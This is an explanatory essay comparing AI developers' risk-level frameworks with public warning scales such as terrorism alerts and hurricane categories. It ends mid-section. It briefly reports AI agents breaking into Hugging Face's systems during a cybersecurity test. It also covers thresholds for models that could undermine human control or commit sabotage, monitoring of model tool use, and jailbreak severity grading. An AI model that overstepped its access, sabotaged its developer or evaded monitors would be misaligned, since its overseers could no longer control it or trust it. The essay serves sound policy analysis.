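# Designing tiered AI risk levels so that every level carries information

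## Public warning scales and AI risk levels: what they are and where they stand

A warning scale is a public, ordered set of levels that an authority uses to tell people how serious a danger is. Governments and scientific bodies run such scales for terrorism, avalanches, storms, volcanoes, asteroids and epidemics. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have similarly sorted new models into levels according to the harm a model could cause, or help someone cause, and attached safety measures to the levels. The European Union has since taken up the idea in its guidance for AI developers.

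Several public warning scales have decades of records on which levels officials used, what readers took the levels to mean, and how often the danger occurred. AI risk levels have almost no such records, so the older scales are probably the best evidence of how a set of levels can fail its readers.

### What a reader expects of a level

Warning scales are ordinal, meaning they rank dangers without fixing the distance between levels. For example, the Saffir–Simpson scale sorts hurricanes into five categories by sustained wind speed. Category 2 covers 96 to 110 miles per hour, and Category 4 covers 130 to 156, a band nearly twice as wide. A Category 4 hurricane is worse than a Category 2, but the scale gives no basis for calling it twice as bad or for averaging the two categories.

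To be useful, a warning level must stand for a claim about the world that could turn out true or false, and it must give at least some readers a reason to act differently than they would one level down. People learn little from the order of the levels alone. If officials raise a terrorism alert from yellow to orange, a shopkeeper learns that they think the threat has grown, but may still not know what orange means or what to do about it.

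Here, "level" and "tier" both mean one step of a scale. A cut-off is the point where one level ends and the next begins. A capability threshold is a cut-off defined by what an AI model can do.

### The public scales

The United States introduced a colour-coded terrorism scale, the Homeland Security Advisory System, in 2002, with five levels from green (low) to red (severe). In 2011 the government replaced it with the National Terrorism Advisory System, under which officials issue dated notices about threats instead of keeping a colour permanently in effect. The United Kingdom has kept a standing scale of five terrorism threat levels, from low to critical, each of which indicates how likely an attack is.

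Avalanche services in Europe and North America rate danger from 1 (low) to 5 ("very high" in Europe, "extreme" in North America), based on how easily the snow will release, how widespread the unstable slopes are and how big the slides could get. Hurricane categories depend only on wind speed, not on rain or flooding. The US Storm Prediction Center publishes severe-thunderstorm outlooks in five categories, from marginal to high, which forecasters derive from the probability of tornadoes, hail or damaging wind near any given point. The UK's Met Office issues yellow, amber and red weather warnings and picks the colour from a grid of likelihood against impact, so yellow can mean that minor disruption is likely or that a disaster is possible but unlikely.

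US volcanologists use four volcanic alert levels (normal, advisory, watch, warning) and a separate colour code for aviation, while other countries have their own scales. The Torino scale rates an asteroid's possible collision with Earth from 0 to 10, based on the probability of impact and the energy it would release. The World Health Organization long had only one alert level, a "public health emergency of international concern", which its Director-General could declare. Amended rules that took effect in September 2025 added a higher level, the pandemic emergency.

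### Capability, hazard and two kinds of risk

Anyone rating an AI model has to distinguish four things that people conflate in ordinary speech: capability, hazard, inherent risk and residual risk. A model's ability to find flaws in hospital software and write code to exploit them is a capability. A hazard is a harmful event that the capability could lead to, such as a criminal using the model to shut down a hospital's computers. Inherent risk is how likely and how severe such events would be without any safeguards. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests or checking who its customers are.

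In an invented example, the model without safeguards would lead to twenty such attacks a year at $5 million each, an expected annual loss of $100 million. If safeguards stop nineteen of the twenty, the residual risk is $5 million. A much weaker model that has no safeguards but would enable only one attack a year has the same residual risk. The two models would therefore be on the same level of a residual risk scale but far apart on a capability scale. If thieves copied the strong model and removed its safeguards, its expected annual loss would return to $100 million.

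### The AI scales in December 2026

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) comes closest to a warning scale in the ordinary sense. The company tracks three areas of capability and sets two thresholds in each, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

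| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, for people with basic technical training who want to create a known threat | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the whole production cycle of a threat without a person |
| Cybersecurity | Removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without a person, or devising and executing new attack strategies from a general goal |
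| AI self-improvement | As much effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automated AI research, for instance a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model can also fall short of High, so each area has three possible results, the lowest of which has no name. Until April 2025 there were four levels: Low, Medium, High and Critical. OpenAI explained the cut in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* as a move to two thresholds that correspond to specific operational commitments.

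OpenAI rates its models separately in each risk area. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes the ratings OpenAI published in November for its two newest models. Both are Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra is High for self-improvement. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for that release, has separate evaluations for High and Critical biological capability, but only Critical ones for cybersecurity and only High ones for self-improvement, presumably because those were the cut-offs still in doubt.

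The two names may not last. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. The November ratings still use the old levels.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, has two kinds of threshold. A Critical Capability Level is the minimum set of capabilities a model without added safeguards would need to cause severe harm along some foreseeable path. A Tracked Capability Level, which Google introduced in April 2026, is a lower threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons have one of each, while cyberattack and harmful manipulation have only a critical level, and the one for manipulation is still exploratory.

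For AI research and misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend), Google has three steps. The lowest is a tracked level for models that are stealthy enough, and aware enough of their own situation, that Google cannot rule out that they would significantly undermine human control. Above it are two critical levels, one for AI that has substantially accelerated AI progress and one for AI that can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI. Counting the range below the lowest threshold, there are therefore two possible levels for cyberattack, three for weapons and four for research. Google also sets "alert thresholds" below each critical level to give warning before a model reaches it.

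Google assesses inherent and residual risk in separate steps. Its staff first set the level by comparing a model's capabilities with the thresholds. They then test the safeguards and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, started with a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and has since mostly replaced it with a list of capability thresholds. The levels at first classified both models and safeguards, but in October 2024 the company narrowed the term to groups of safeguards. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the levels only as labels, such as "ASL-3", for the protections on existing models. For future models, it has a table of four capability thresholds. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for novel kinds. The third covers AI systems with so much access and autonomy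 that they could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences later on, and the fourth covers automated research. The two weapons thresholds can be ranked, but it is hard to say whether the sabotage threshold ranks above or below them. Anthropic had acknowledged this problem in 2025, writing that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it write their own risk tiers for each "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. They are to define the tiers by measurable capabilities and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, has published a template drawn mainly from the Code's safety chapter. It includes a heading for the developer's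 estimate of when its models will reach higher tiers.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in response to the Code, has three tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control (people no longer being able to direct or shut down a model), and treats manipulation as exploratory. In cyber offence and weapons, Tiers 2 and 3 repeat the High and Critical thresholds almost word for word, so Tier 1 in effect names the band below High, which the Preparedness Framework leaves blank. The bar for harm is much lower, though. Systemic risk here includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the Preparedness Framework refers to thousands of deaths. The two frameworks use nearly identical thresholds despite these different definitions of harm, which suggests that the levels specify a capability much more precisely than the amount of harm it could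 cause.

### Four faults

The record of public scales points to four faults, and AI levels are open to all of them.

Some levels are never used, which can be harmless. The top level of the Torino scale is empty because astronomers have found no asteroid certain to hit Earth and cause a global catastrophe, but they would use it if they found one. This is a reserve level. A dead level is one whose conditions can hardly ever be met in practice, so people learn nothing when it is not in force. A level that everything reaches is just as uninformative. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, grants that Low and Medium could count as non-functional, since every model would be at least Low and any decent one at least Medium. It still defends them because they helped readers think about how far along a model was. This is a fair reason to use the levels as an aid to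 thinking, but a weaker reason to use them to guide action.

Readers may also see only two levels, safe and dangerous, even when a scale has more. The temptation is strong with AI because the public sees a company either release a model or hold it back. GPT-6.2 Astra was released to customers with a Critical rating in cybersecurity. Readers who think "critical" means "too dangerous to release" will find that baffling, and those who assume any released model is safe will ignore the rating.

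A risk level can also leave its certainty unstated. "High" can mean that testers saw a model do the dangerous thing, or that they could not rule it out. OpenAI says in the governance framework that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. This precaution may well be wise, but the label alone doesn't show whether a rating rests on a demonstration. A rating below the threshold can hide as much doubt. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automated research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

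The remaining fault is that nobody checks the ratings against later outcomes. Weather forecasters can compare each outlook with the storms that followed. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. Anthropic provides for outside reviewers, with no financial stake in the company, who publish their comments on its risk reports. Their review is a real check on the reasoning, but it doesn't test whether higher ratings went with more harm. Anthropic's yearly third-party review covers only procedure.

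### Where the comparison is weak

People probably read an ordered set of labels in much the same way whatever the labels are for, so findings about wording and perception should apply fairly well to AI. Other lessons need more care, because most warning scales rate a changing situation, while AI levels rate a product.

Avalanche and terrorism levels go down as well as up, because snow settles and plots end. AI risk levels tend to stay up, because a model that could write exploits in March can still write them in June. OpenAI also measures biological assistance against the tools of 2021, so a model stays High even if the same help has since become commonplace. Hurricane categories are perhaps the closest comparison, since they too describe the strength of the hazard itself and leave out who is in its path. However, users can find better ways to draw out a model's abilities after it has been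 tested, so OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The other large difference is that an AI developer usually rates its own model and bears the consequences, whereas a forecaster has no commercial stake in the storm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's first Critical rating was accompanied by delays to parts of the model's development and release. Such delays give a developer a motive to rate low, but a high rating also advertises a powerful product, and it isn't obvious which incentive is stronger. Public scales face similar pressures, since a government that raises a terrorism level takes the political consequences, but the conflict is rarely so direct.

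AI developers also have far fewer ratings to check against outcomes. Avalanche services issue bulletins daily through the winter, which over the years gives them thousands of ratings to compare with what the snow did. AI developers rate a handful of major models a year, against harms so large that a good record would contain none. The scales also keep changing. Anthropic went through nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, so ratings may not be comparable from one year to the next.

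## Deciding what the scale rates and what each level triggers

Designers of a warning scale first have to choose what its levels measure. For an AI model, they can rate its capabilities, the risk it would pose without safeguards, the risk that remains with safeguards in place, or the strength of the safeguards. They tend to pick whatever is easiest to measure, as designers did with hurricanes.

### Wind and water

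Herbert Saffir, an engineer, and Robert Simpson, then head of the US National Hurricane Center, devised the hurricane categories around 1970. Early versions listed typical storm surges (seawater that the wind pushes ashore) beside the wind speeds. These surge figures were often wrong because surge also depends on the size of the storm and the shape of the seabed, so the Center removed them in 2010. Hurricane Ike brought a surge of up to 20 feet when it reached Texas as a Category 2 in 2008, while Charley, a small Category 4 that struck Florida in 2004, brought about 7 feet.

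The categories now describe wind accurately, but wind causes few hurricane deaths. Edward Rappaport of the Hurricane Center found in 2014 that water caused about 90 percent of the deaths directly due to Atlantic storms in the United States between 1963 and 2012. Storm surge accounted for about half of all these deaths, flooding from rain for about a quarter, and wind for 5 to 10 percent. Someone who lives beside a river and stays home because the storm is "only" a Category 1 is using a wind rating to judge the risk of flooding.

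Researchers have proposed several replacements. In 2007 Mark Powell and Timothy Reinhold suggested adding up the wind's energy across the whole storm and deriving separate ratings for wind and surge damage. In 2021 Nadia Bloemendaal and colleagues proposed a Tropical Cyclone Severity Scale, which rates wind, surge and rain separately. Its overall category is the worst of the three ratings, raised when more than one is severe. The Hurricane Center has kept the wind categories, but since 2017 it has also issued separate storm surge warnings.

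AI developers could easily repeat the mistake. OpenAI rates models only on dangers that are plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 it dropped persuasion because persuasion didn't meet these criteria, and it now handles that danger through rules on how people may use its products. Requiring dangers to be measurable is reasonable, since nobody can assign a level without a way to test for it. But storm surge was removed from the hurricane categories because of the same requirement, and it continued to drown people. A reader who sees no High rating may well conclude that a model is harmless in areas OpenAI doesn't rate.

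### What each choice requires

Most developers rate a model's capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares twelve companies' policies, lists capability thresholds first among the elements they share. At OpenAI, staff run automated tests with pass marks they set in advance, and safety advisers can then order a "deep dive", such as an attack exercise by human experts or a study in a biology laboratory. The company uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that when experts set GPT-6 Astra to work on a well-protected web browser, the model found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file.

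Outsiders can repeat tests like these only if the developer gives them the version that doesn't refuse requests or publishes the model's weights. The computing power used in training is a cruder proxy for capability. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says a regulator can know this amount in advance. A compute threshold is easy to check from records, but two models trained with the same computing power can differ considerably in capability.

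Anyone rating inherent risk has to estimate three things that a capability level leaves out: how many people would misuse the model, how well their targets are defended and how much damage they would do. In the simplest case, the expected yearly harm is the number of attempted attacks, times the amount the model adds to each attempt's chance of success, times the loss from each success. In an invented example, tests put the increase in the chance of success at two percentage points, and each success costs $50 million. With 20 attempts a year the expected loss is $20 million, and with 2,000 it is $2 billion. Even a developer that measured the increase exactly could get the expected loss wrong by a factor of 100, because only police and intelligence agencies have much idea how many people are trying.

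Nuclear regulators rate something close to inherent risk. The US Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into hazard categories by the harm an uncontrolled release would cause. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, calls for government agencies to set AI hazard levels in the same way, with required safeguards for each level. Taking the job away from developers would remove a conflict of interest, and the agencies know more about attackers. However, inspectors can weigh a facility's plutonium and calculate how it would spread, whereas nobody has a comparable inventory for an AI model.

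A hospital or a legislator probably most wants to know the residual risk. To estimate it, a rater needs the same information as for inherent risk, plus how well the safeguards hold. When OpenAI tested whether its models could be tricked into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once nearly 60 percent of the time with Astra and more than 99 percent of the time with Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also monitors accounts and can cut off suspicious users. The residual risk therefore depends on how patient the attackers are and how quickly the company notices them, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

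A scale can also rate the safeguards. An auditor can verify these more easily than anything else on the list, because a company either has encrypted the model's weights and restricted who can copy them or it hasn't. But a safeguard rating doesn't show how dangerous the model is. A careful company could put a weak model behind excellent security, and a reader who saw only the security rating might conclude that the model is dangerous, or that it is safe.

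### From two scores to one

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gave each model two scores in each of four areas: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. For the "pre-mitigation" score, staff tested the model without safeguards, including versions they had trained for misuse. For the "post-mitigation" score, they ran the same tests with safeguards in place.

If a model scored High before safeguards, OpenAI had to tighten security around it, because someone who stole the model could run it without the safeguards. After safeguards, the model had to score Medium or below for OpenAI to release it, and High or below for OpenAI to continue developing it.

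OpenAI called these risk levels, but it defined them by capability. For example, a model reached Medium in cybersecurity if it made attackers much more productive, such as by more than halving the time they needed for key tasks. The definitions don't include the number of attackers. The second score therefore measured how much of the capability testers could still access despite the safeguards, which is only one part of residual risk.

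The 2025 version dropped the post-mitigation score, which had four possible values. OpenAI's staff now rate the capability and write a separate report on the safeguards, including an assessment of the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group then makes what is in effect a yes-or-no judgment on whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" that risk.

There is a good case for rating capability alone. Training a model to refuse doesn't make it less capable, and its rating shouldn't change every time someone adjusts a filter. The old method also made it easy to mistake a Medium score after safeguards for a property of the model, when the score would no longer hold if someone found a new way around the safeguards.

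Still, readers lost useful information. Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI could have released Astra only after scoring it Medium or below with its safeguards on, so the public would have seen one score for the model's power and another for what OpenAI thought an attacker could still do with it. Now the public sees a "Critical" rating and a release, and has to read a long document to understand how the two fit together. It would be better to publish both ratings under different names so that nobody confuses them.

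### Levels for safeguards, and arguments in place of lists

Microbiologists rate danger and protection on separate scales. They sort pathogens into risk groups and laboratories into biosafety levels, and a pathogen's group number doesn't always match the level of the lab that handles it. HIV belongs to Risk Group 3, but hospital laboratories routinely handle patients' blood samples at Biosafety Level 2 because the virus is hard to catch from ordinary work with a sample. Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels, but until it narrowed the term in 2024, "ASL-3" could describe either how dangerous a model was or how well it was protected.

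Anthropic's capability thresholds still didn't fall into shared levels. A model might cross a threshold for weapons long before it could automate research, or the other way round, and the two capabilities need different protections. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents won't stop a model from sabotaging its developer's code. If one level covers both dangers, the company has to apply some protections too early or others too late.

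Anthropic originally intended to list the controls for each level before it had a model that needed them. In 2026 it dropped these lists for future levels and instead required itself to argue, when a model crosses a threshold, that its protections are adequate.

There are good reasons to replace a list of controls with an argument. A list written two years early is a guess about how attackers will behave and which defences will work. If the guess is wrong, the company must either spend money on useless controls or rewrite its policy under pressure, and each rewrite looks like a retreat even when it isn't. An argument can be based on the actual model and on how the safeguards work together.

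On the other hand, outsiders can check a list item by item. To check an argument they need expertise and access to the evidence, and experts with that access may still disagree about whether it succeeds. The company also writes the argument when it most wants to release the model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy group's comparison of AI companies, urged Anthropic to reverse changes it made in this version of its policy. The index also criticised the industry's frameworks for "weak teeth", such as a lack of numerical thresholds and independent audits.

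The lists were probably worse at protecting people from unfamiliar dangers, but they made it clearer in advance what each level meant. A customer or a government could read the list for the next level and know what the company would do on reaching it. Anthropic could recover much of that clarity by naming a few minimum controls for each threshold and requiring an argument for everything else.

### Does the level change what anyone does?

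Designers can test each level on a scale by asking whether it gives some reader a reason to act differently. That reader can be an engineer at the company, a customer, a hospital's security team or a government minister. Preparation counts as acting, so a level that leads a minister to order a contingency plan passes. If no reader would act differently, the designers should merge the level with a neighbouring one.

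Each level of New Zealand's COVID alert system, introduced in March 2020, set different rules for the whole population. At Level 4 people stayed at home apart from essential trips, and only essential businesses opened. At Level 3 cafés could sell takeaways and builders could go back to work. Shops and schools reopened at Level 2, and at Level 1 life was close to normal, though the border stayed closed. In August 2020 the government wanted rules for Auckland that fitted none of the four levels, so it put the city on "Level 2.5".

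The US military's DEFCON scale runs from 5, for normal readiness, down to 1, for maximum readiness, and commanders have plans for each level. Different commands can be at different levels. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, went to DEFCON 2 while most other American forces stayed at 3. By contrast, the directive that set up the US colour scale suggested measures for federal agencies but included no actions for the public to take when the colour changed.

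DEFCON doesn't work well as a template for AI risk levels because it rates the response. A DEFCON level is a decision by commanders rather than a claim about the enemy, so nobody can check it against events as they could a forecast. An AI scale needs cut-offs defined by facts about the AI model or the danger, with an action attached to each.

The levels at OpenAI and Google come out as follows.

| Level | What it marks or triggers | Does anyone act differently? |
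|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High | Stronger security in all three areas. Protection against misuse before release in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, also protection against the model's own misconduct before large-scale internal use | Yes: staff add protections, and customers meet more refusals |
| OpenAI: Critical | Safeguards during development as well as before release | Yes: staff restrict their own work on the model |
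| Google: Tracked | A capability that could lead to significant but not severe harm | Only if staff test or protect the model in ways they otherwise wouldn't |
| Google: Critical | A capability that could lead to severe harm, so Google must judge whether the risk left by its safeguards is acceptable | Yes: staff can't treat the model as acceptable without that judgment |

OpenAI's High level passes this test, but a High rating means different things in different areas. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that a High rating in self-improvement triggers only security controls. Someone who knows how OpenAI responded to a High rating in biology can't assume it will respond the same way to one in self-improvement.

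Google's Tracked level is harder to judge. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says developers' thresholds can trigger extra scrutiny, extra safeguards or both. Extra scrutiny is enough for the level to pass if it means tests that staff would otherwise skip, but not if Google watches all its advanced models equally closely anyway.

### What happened when a model reached Critical

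Until 2026, nobody could be sure what OpenAI's Critical level would trigger. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for that level, but it also said it expected to revise the framework before any model reached Critical.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. This was milder than halting all development, although one could argue that the new controls were the missing standard and that OpenAI was free to proceed once it had them. OpenAI planned to revise the framework but had not yet done so.

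The rating's clearest effect was on monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company already required automated monitors for the training and testing of its strongest models whenever they could use tools. After August 7 it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. If a monitor raises an alert about a critical security boundary and staff can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

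Other measures are harder to attribute to the risk level. OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks, but it did so after its AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. It would presumably have tightened its security after that regardless of Astra's rating.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the first announcement. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers and warned other customers that its checks might interrupt legitimate work. Customers therefore had some reason to care about the rating.

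For people who don't use the model, a Critical rating is much like a change of colour on the old US terrorism scale. A hospital's security team learns that software now exists that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, and might reasonably decide to install security updates within days instead of weeks. But the rating includes no such advice. OpenAI could add a line or two for defenders to each rating with very little effort.

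A level's trigger can also change while its definition stays the same. OpenAI says it may relax its safeguards for a capability if a competitor releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards. It would have to confirm that this had happened, judge that relaxing them didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. The reasoning is sound up to a point, since refusing a request does little good if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But the safeguards that a High rating triggers could then change from one year to the next, so readers would have to check which ones currently apply.

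### One rating or several

Most models are dangerous in some areas and not in others, so a scale's designers have to decide whether to combine the ratings. OpenAI used to rate models in four areas and also publish an overall level, which was the highest of the four ratings. In 2024, GPT-4o was Medium overall because of persuasion alone. Later that year, OpenAI's o1 was also Medium overall, but it was rated Medium for both persuasion and weapons. A reader who followed only the overall level would have missed the weapons rating, which was the more worrying of the two.

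Taking the highest rating at least prevents a low score in one area from cancelling a high score in another, which adding or averaging scores would allow. This problem has come up again with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy.

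An earlier draft from Anthropic uses similar criteria and gives the method of combining them. A rater scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
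- discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn of it

The rater then adds up the scores and converts the total into one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0 whatever its other scores.

Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. One jailbreak gives expert attackers enormous help but works on few targets, takes some effort to use and is known only to the researcher who reported it, so it scores 4, 1, 2 and 0. Another barely helps anyone, but everybody knows about it, so it scores 1, 1, 1 and 4. Both total 7, as do 60 other combinations with some capability gain. The developer should keep the powerful jailbreak secret and fix it before anyone else finds it. Keeping the weak one secret is pointless, and fixing it can probably wait. The total doesn't show how powerful or how widely known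 each jailbreak is, and the developer needs both facts to choose between these responses.

Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below, so adding the scores makes sense if a point on any axis multiplies the expected harm by the same factor. Adding points then amounts to multiplying the harm, and equal totals mean equal harm. But there is no particular reason to expect the factors to be equal. If a point of capability gain multiplied the harm by five and a point on any other axis only doubled it, the powerful jailbreak in the example would be about sixteen times as harmful as the weak one.

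Anthropic's draft partly fixes this by letting raters raise the level above the calculated one, though not lower it. They might raise it when a narrow, unreliable jailbreak exposes a serious unknown flaw in widely used software. This should correct some of the levels that the sum sets too low but none that it sets too high, and it makes the level depend more on who does the rating.

The draft handles a changing baseline well. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would be severe. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would add no capability and its level would be zero. OpenAI's biological threshold can't adjust in this way because it always compares models with the tools of 2021.

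Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looks for lessons in the systems that security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. The best known, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10, which is published with a short code that records the rating on each component. A security team that cares mainly about attacks over the internet can check the component that covers them and ignore the total. An AI developer could likewise publish the four scores for a jailbreak beside its level.

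A newer system, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, produces a recommended action instead of a number. The user answers a series of questions, such as whether anyone is already exploiting the flaw, and the answers determine the action. In the US government's version, the most urgent result is "Act". This kind of system passes the action test by design, though different organisations may get different recommendations for the same flaw.

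Jailbreak ratings could benefit from that link to action, because researchers who report jailbreaks currently have little say over what happens next. Gleave complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that AI companies listen to reports but dispute how severe the problem is, set their own timetable for fixing it and don't guarantee that they will act. A common scale would help with the dispute over severity. Each level would also need a deadline for the fix, which would help with the other two complaints.

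## Finding levels that are never used

A level with a clear definition and an action attached to it still gives readers no information if the officials in charge never move to it or never leave it. The simplest check is to measure how long a scale has spent at each level. The old American terrorism scale does very badly by this measure.

### Nine years of yellow

The Homeland Security Advisory System had five levels: green (low), blue (guarded), yellow (elevated), orange (high) and red (severe). It began at yellow on March 12, 2002. Officials raised the whole country to orange five times, all in the first two years.

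| Country at orange | Days | Occasion |
|---|---|---|
| September 10–24, 2002 | 15 | First anniversary of the September 11 attacks |
| February 7–27, 2003 | 21 | Intelligence about possible attacks on hotels and apartment buildings |
| March 17–April 16, 2003 | 31 | Invasion of Iraq |
| May 20–30, 2003 | 11 | Bombings in Riyadh and Casablanca |
| December 21, 2003–January 9, 2004 | 20 | Intelligence about large attacks over the holidays |

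The scale ran for 3,333 days, until April 26, 2011. The country as a whole spent 98 of them, about 3 percent, at orange and the rest at yellow. The national colour last changed in January 2004, more than seven years before the scale ended. Officials never used green or blue. They used red once, in August 2006, after British police broke up a plot to blow up airliners over the Atlantic. It applied only to flights from Britain, and officials lowered it to orange after three days.

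From 2004 on, officials raised the level only for particular sectors. They raised it to orange for some financial firms for three months in 2004, and for public transport for five weeks after the London bombings of July 2005. In August 2006 they raised all other flights to orange and left them there until the scale ended. Zuckerman (2012), in *National Terrorism Threat Level*, counts 17 changes in total.

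In 2004 Columbus, Georgia, argued in court that the yellow, or "elevated", threat level had justified making everyone at a protest walk through metal detectors. A federal appeals court disagreed, writing that after two and a half years of yellow it could not "consider this a particularly exceptional condition".

The colour probably stuck for several reasons. The government published no criteria for the levels, so nobody could say what would turn the country blue, and any official who lowered the colour risked being blamed for the next attack. The scale also gave the whole country one colour, so the rating followed the most threatened places, even though green might have suited rural Montana for all 3,333 days.

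Raising the colour was also disruptive. A move from yellow to orange came with advice to federal agencies to restrict access to buildings and perhaps cancel events. James Carafano, a security expert who served on the task force that later reviewed the scale, called it "a blunt instrument" in the Christian Science Monitor's *Terror probe*. When federal agents arrested Najibullah Zazi in September 2009 over a plot to bomb the New York subway, they sent warnings to local police, but the country stayed at yellow.

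### The 2009 task force

The review took place that summer. Security Debrief's *Six Major Themes* reproduces the task force's main findings. Police forces, agencies and companies had used the levels reasonably well for planning, but the public was indifferent to them at best. The task force thought the main fault was that the level went up more easily than it came down.

The members were evenly split on whether to keep the colours, but they agreed that any scale the government kept should have three levels instead of five, with "guarded" as the normal state. They also wanted a raised level to drop back to guarded within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up, and they wanted officials to explain afterwards what had happened to the threat.

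The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) contains an exchange that supports the finding about the public. Harold Schaitberger, a council member who led the firefighters' union, said that New York, Washington and, he assumed, most big cities had been in "a permanent orange" since 2001. He was right about New York, which kept its own level at orange throughout, but William Webster, who co-chaired the task force, told him that most of the country was at yellow. If a member of the department's own advisory council was unsure of the colour, ordinary travellers are unlikely to have known it.

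The 15-day rule would probably have helped more than the cut to three levels. The alert level for flights stayed at orange for 1,721 days in a row from August 2006. If each extension had also lasted 15 days, officials would have had to find a new reason more than a hundred times.

### Alerts that nobody issues

The government went further than the task force and abolished the colours, replacing them in April 2011 with the National Terrorism Advisory System. This system has two kinds of alert. An elevated alert warns of a credible threat, and an imminent alert warns of one that is credible, specific and impending. Each comes with an end date and advice on what to do.

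By September 2012 the department had not issued an alert at either level. Zuckerman approved, because the public no longer heard vague warnings at every airport. That view was reasonable after 17 months, but it became harder to defend. The department issued no alert after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, and by the summer of 2025, 14 years after the system began, it still hadn't used either level.

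Zuckerman counts 52 foiled Islamist-inspired plots between September 2001 and September 2012, so there was no shortage of plots. The problem is probably how the levels are defined. A threat has to be credible and specific to qualify, but once officials know that much about a plot, they can usually arrest the plotters, and a public alert might tip them off.

In December 2015, two weeks after a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the department added a third kind of notice, the bulletin. The department said terrorism had entered a "new phase", in which people radicalised online might attack with little warning. Officials can issue a bulletin about a general trend without knowing of any particular plot, and have done so many times, including in June 2025 after American air strikes on Iran. The bulletin serves much the same purpose as yellow did, although officials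 give it an end date and explain what worries them.

### Britain's record

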